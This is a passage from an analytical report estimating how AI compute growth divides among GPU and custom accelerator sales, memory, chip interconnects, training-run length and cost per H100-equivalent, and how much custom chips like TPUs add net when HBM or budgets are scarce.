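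The estimates for 2026 are rougher. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in its third quarter (May to July). Trainium probably added up to 0.4 million and Ascend about 0.2 million, if their estimated annual totals are spread evenly over the quarters. On the same basis, Nvidia's expected 23 million H100e for 2026 comes to about 5.8 million a quarter. AMD might add 0.4 million, assuming its sales doubled in a year. TPUs, Trainium and Ascend would then make up 2.6 million of the 8.8 million total, or 30%. The total seems about right, because 2.5 times the sales in the same months of 2025 would be 8.3 million.

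The share of non-GPU accelerators doesn't seem to have risen much since 2025. TPUs gained share, growing about 2.9 times in a year, while Trainium and Ascend probably grew more slowly than the market. The estimate also depends on which quarter is used. Broadcom shipped only half as many H100-equivalents of TPUs in the previous quarter, and with that figure the share would be just over 20%.

The TPU may gain more by the end of the year. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was 3.2 times as high as a year earlier, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects $21.7 billion next quarter, 30% more than this quarter. But that revenue also comes from network chips and from accelerators for other customers, including OpenAI.

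TPUs make up a similar share of the stock of chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had almost 4 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025 (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Google's total stock, including GPUs, was about 5 million H100e, or roughly a quarter of the world's, so its TPUs made up about a fifth.

### Arithmetic and everything else

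Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic speed grew 2.6 times. The first figure is based on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which also takes account of memory and links. Growth in 8-bit arithmetic therefore leaves a factor of about 1.8 unexplained.

Because the two factors multiply, they are easiest to compare by counting doublings. Arithmetic's growth of 4.6 times is 2.2 doublings, and the growth of 2.6 times from everything else is about 1.4. By this measure, called a log share, arithmetic accounts for 63% of the growth and everything else for 37%.

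Much of the 37% probably comes from Nvidia's newer racks replacing older servers as the typical AI hardware. By the index, a GB300 in a rack does about ten times as much agent work per H100e as an H100. At the end of September 2025, Blackwell GPUs made up about 35% of all the computing power in Epoch AI's table. If Nvidia supplied two thirds of the computing power added over the next year, the share of Blackwell and newer GPUs rose to about 54%. If all of those GPUs performed like GB300s in racks and every other chip performed like an H100, agent capacity per H100e would have grown by a factor of 1.4.

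That leaves a factor of about 1.2. Some of it may come from GB300s replacing GB200s, which have less memory, and from Google moving from TPU v6e to Ironwood.

The headline figures don't separate memory from links, but the scores of individual systems give a rough idea. The rack's larger network raises a GB300's score 1.9 times, which is 28% of the doublings in its tenfold advantage. If the same proportion applies to the whole unexplained factor, the growth divides like this:

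| | Growth factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.6 | 63% |
| Links between chips | about 1.2 | about 10% |
| Memory, number formats and other differences | about 1.5 | about 27% |

The last two rows are only a rough guide. The GB300 does three times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, while the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. If the index includes this 4-bit speed, some of the growth in the last row comes from arithmetic that H100e counts leave out. Memory probably matters more, though, because agents need large KV caches.

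The 37% also depends on the workload. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that AI agents vary widely in the memory bandwidth and capacity they need per unit of arithmetic. For short prompts, small models or training, the extra factor could be close to one.

### Training runs

Growth in the largest training runs divides up differently, because developers can also train for longer. Epoch AI studied notable models since 2018 and estimated how fast three factors grew:

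| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to growth of about 3.6 times a year, while the total computing power of the runs grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI explains that the two figures differ because many models lack data for at least one factor. Among models with data for all three, the product grew 4.3 times a year, close to the total. Among the five largest runs at any time, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth instead of 40%.

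Other estimates of total growth are similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year for notable models since 2010, but Epoch AI's latest figure for the largest language models is five times a year since 2020.

A third of the growth came from longer training runs, which needed no new hardware. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for long. At 1.53 times a year, a run that took one month in 2018 would take almost 20 months by 2025, and the model would be out of date before it was finished. If runs stopped getting longer, growth from the other two factors would be about 2.4 times a year, close to the growth in chip sales.

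Epoch AI's figures don't separate GPUs from TPUs or include memory and networks as factors. But the number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, which compounds to 39 times as many after seven years, and this was possible only because networks also improved, since all the chips have to exchange results regularly. Without better networks and memory, utilisation would probably have fallen steeply instead of staying around 40%.

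### More computing power per dollar

The computing power that a dollar buys has also grown, by 49% a year since 2023 after adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Data on training runs implies a similar gain of 43% a year, since the computing power used per run has grown about fivefold a year while the cost per run has grown 3.5-fold.

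If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much as the year before, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 56% of the growth and better value for 44%. These shares are approximate because the two rates cover slightly different periods.

Epoch AI's January table can be used to estimate how much the cheaper custom chips contributed. Dividing the cost of all chips sold in a quarter by their total speed gives an average price per H100e. The 2024 average leaves out Amazon's oldest chips because the table has no price for them.

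| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | $24,600 | $16,100 | 1.5 times |
| All accelerators | $22,000 | $13,100 | 1.7 times |

Most of the improvement in price came from better GPUs, which alone account for a factor of about 1.5. The growing share of cheaper chips raised this to 1.7, an extra gain of about 10%. In the third quarter of 2025, chips other than GPUs made up 34% of the H100e sold and 35% of the rated power, but only 19% of the cost. These figures somewhat overstate their cost advantage, because the TPU and Trainium prices leave out the design work that Google and Amazon do themselves.

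### Whether custom chips replace GPUs or add to them

A third of the growth came from accelerators other than GPUs, but growth would not necessarily have been a third lower without them. Most of them use the same HBM and advanced packaging as GPUs, and both were scarce. If Google had not bought memory for TPUs, Nvidia might have bought it for GPUs. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) forecast chip production from HBM alone by calculating how many GB300s projected HBM shipments could supply.

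If HBM is the limit, the best chip for raising the H100e total is the one with the most arithmetic per gigabyte:

| Chip | HBM | H100e per 100 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 32 GB | 2.9 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 1.3 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 1.25 |
| Ironwood | 192 GB | 1.2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 0.9 |
| Trainium3 | 144 GB | 0.9 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 0.7 |
| Trainium2 | 96 GB | 0.7 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 0.6 |

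The TPU v6e does more than three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM as a B300, but its small memory makes it poor at running agents. If the measure were memory capacity instead of arithmetic, a chip would add nothing by using HBM that another chip could have used.

HBM isn't the only possible limit. CRN quotes Broadcom's Hock Tan as saying that the company could "ship significantly more", but that it wasn't sure customers could install the chips on time. Electricity may then matter more than memory. Other buyers may simply run out of money. The next table imagines that the memory, power or money spent on each custom chip had gone to B300s instead. It shows how much of the custom chip's peak arithmetic speed the B300s could not have supplied:

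| What is scarce | TPU v6e | Ironwood | Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 70% | 28% | –25% |
| Power for the chips | 26% | 26% | –34% |
| Money for the chips | 74% | 70% | 65% |

A negative figure means that B300s would have supplied more. Trainium2 raises the total only if money is the limit. If memory or power is the limit, the same resources would have produced more arithmetic in a B300, though the B300 doesn't have the same advantage in memory bandwidth.

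The TPU's net contribution depends heavily on whether HBM or money is assumed to be the limit. TPUs supplied two million H100e, about 23% of all the computing power sold in Broadcom's third quarter of 2026. If the chips were all Ironwoods and HBM was the only limit, B300s made with the same memory would have supplied 1.4 million H100e, so the TPU's net contribution was about 6% of the total. If money was the only limit, the TPU's net contribution was about 16%. Compared with B200s, which have as much memory as Ironwood and slightly more arithmetic, the TPU would add nothing if HBM was the only limit.

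The contribution of Huawei's Ascend chips is small, but a larger share of it is likely to be a net addition. Export controls restrict Huawei's supply of HBM, so much of the memory it does get could probably not have gone to Nvidia.

Custom chips probably add more than the memory calculation suggests, partly because a fixed budget buys more computing power if some of the chips are cheaper. Competition may also lower GPU prices, as it apparently did for OpenAI.

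Custom chips also bring in more suppliers. Broadcom, MediaTek, Marvell and Alchip do design and supply work that Nvidia would otherwise have to do, and Nvidia might not have been able to expand as fast on its own. Memory makers can also sign long contracts with more customers, including Google and Amazon, which makes building new factories less risky.

Lower prices and extra orders mostly help over several years, though, because memory factories take years to build. Until then, cheaper chips affect who gets the scarce HBM more than how much is available. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so if Google hadn't bought its HBM, other companies would probably have bought most of it. The 6% figure is therefore a better guide to the TPU's short-term contribution, and the long-term contribution is probably larger.

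### Why no split is final

Even with perfect data, there would be no single correct way to divide the growth between arithmetic, memory and links, because each is useful only with enough of the others. The 70-billion-parameter model from the first section shows the problem. With 295 conversations in a batch, memory and arithmetic limit an H100 equally. Upgrading it to the speeds of a B200, one part at a time, gives these results (leaving the KV caches aside):

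| | Reading the weights | Arithmetic | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20.9 ms | 20.9 ms | 1 |
| With B200 memory only | 8.8 ms | 20.9 ms | 1 |
| With B200 arithmetic only | 20.9 ms | 8.3 ms | 1 |
| With both | 8.8 ms | 8.3 ms | 2.4 |

Improving only the memory or only the arithmetic does not raise output, but improving both raises it by a factor of 2.4. Whichever is improved second therefore appears to account for the whole gain. Averaging over the two orders assigns half the gain to each, but this split is a convention and can't be measured.

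Arithmetic's share of the growth in agent capacity also depends on the order of the improvements, though less strongly. If arithmetic improved first, capacity would rise from 1 to 2.6, which is 44% of the total gain from 1 to 4.6. If it improved last, capacity would rise from 1.8 to 4.6, which is 79% of the gain. The log share of 63% lies between the two and doesn't depend on the order.

Even the log share understates the contribution of memory and links. Each new accelerator comes with its own HBM and links, so the 2.6-fold growth in arithmetic depended on memory and links growing with it. The 37% covers only the improvement beyond that. If the industry had increased arithmetic capacity 2.6-fold without making more HBM, capacity for agents would have grown far less than 2.6-fold.

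The effect of adding a little more of one part now is easier to estimate. When HBM is the limit, another 288 gigabytes lets Nvidia finish one more B300, which adds 2.5 H100e of computing power. Another pair of processor dies would add no computing power until more memory arrived.
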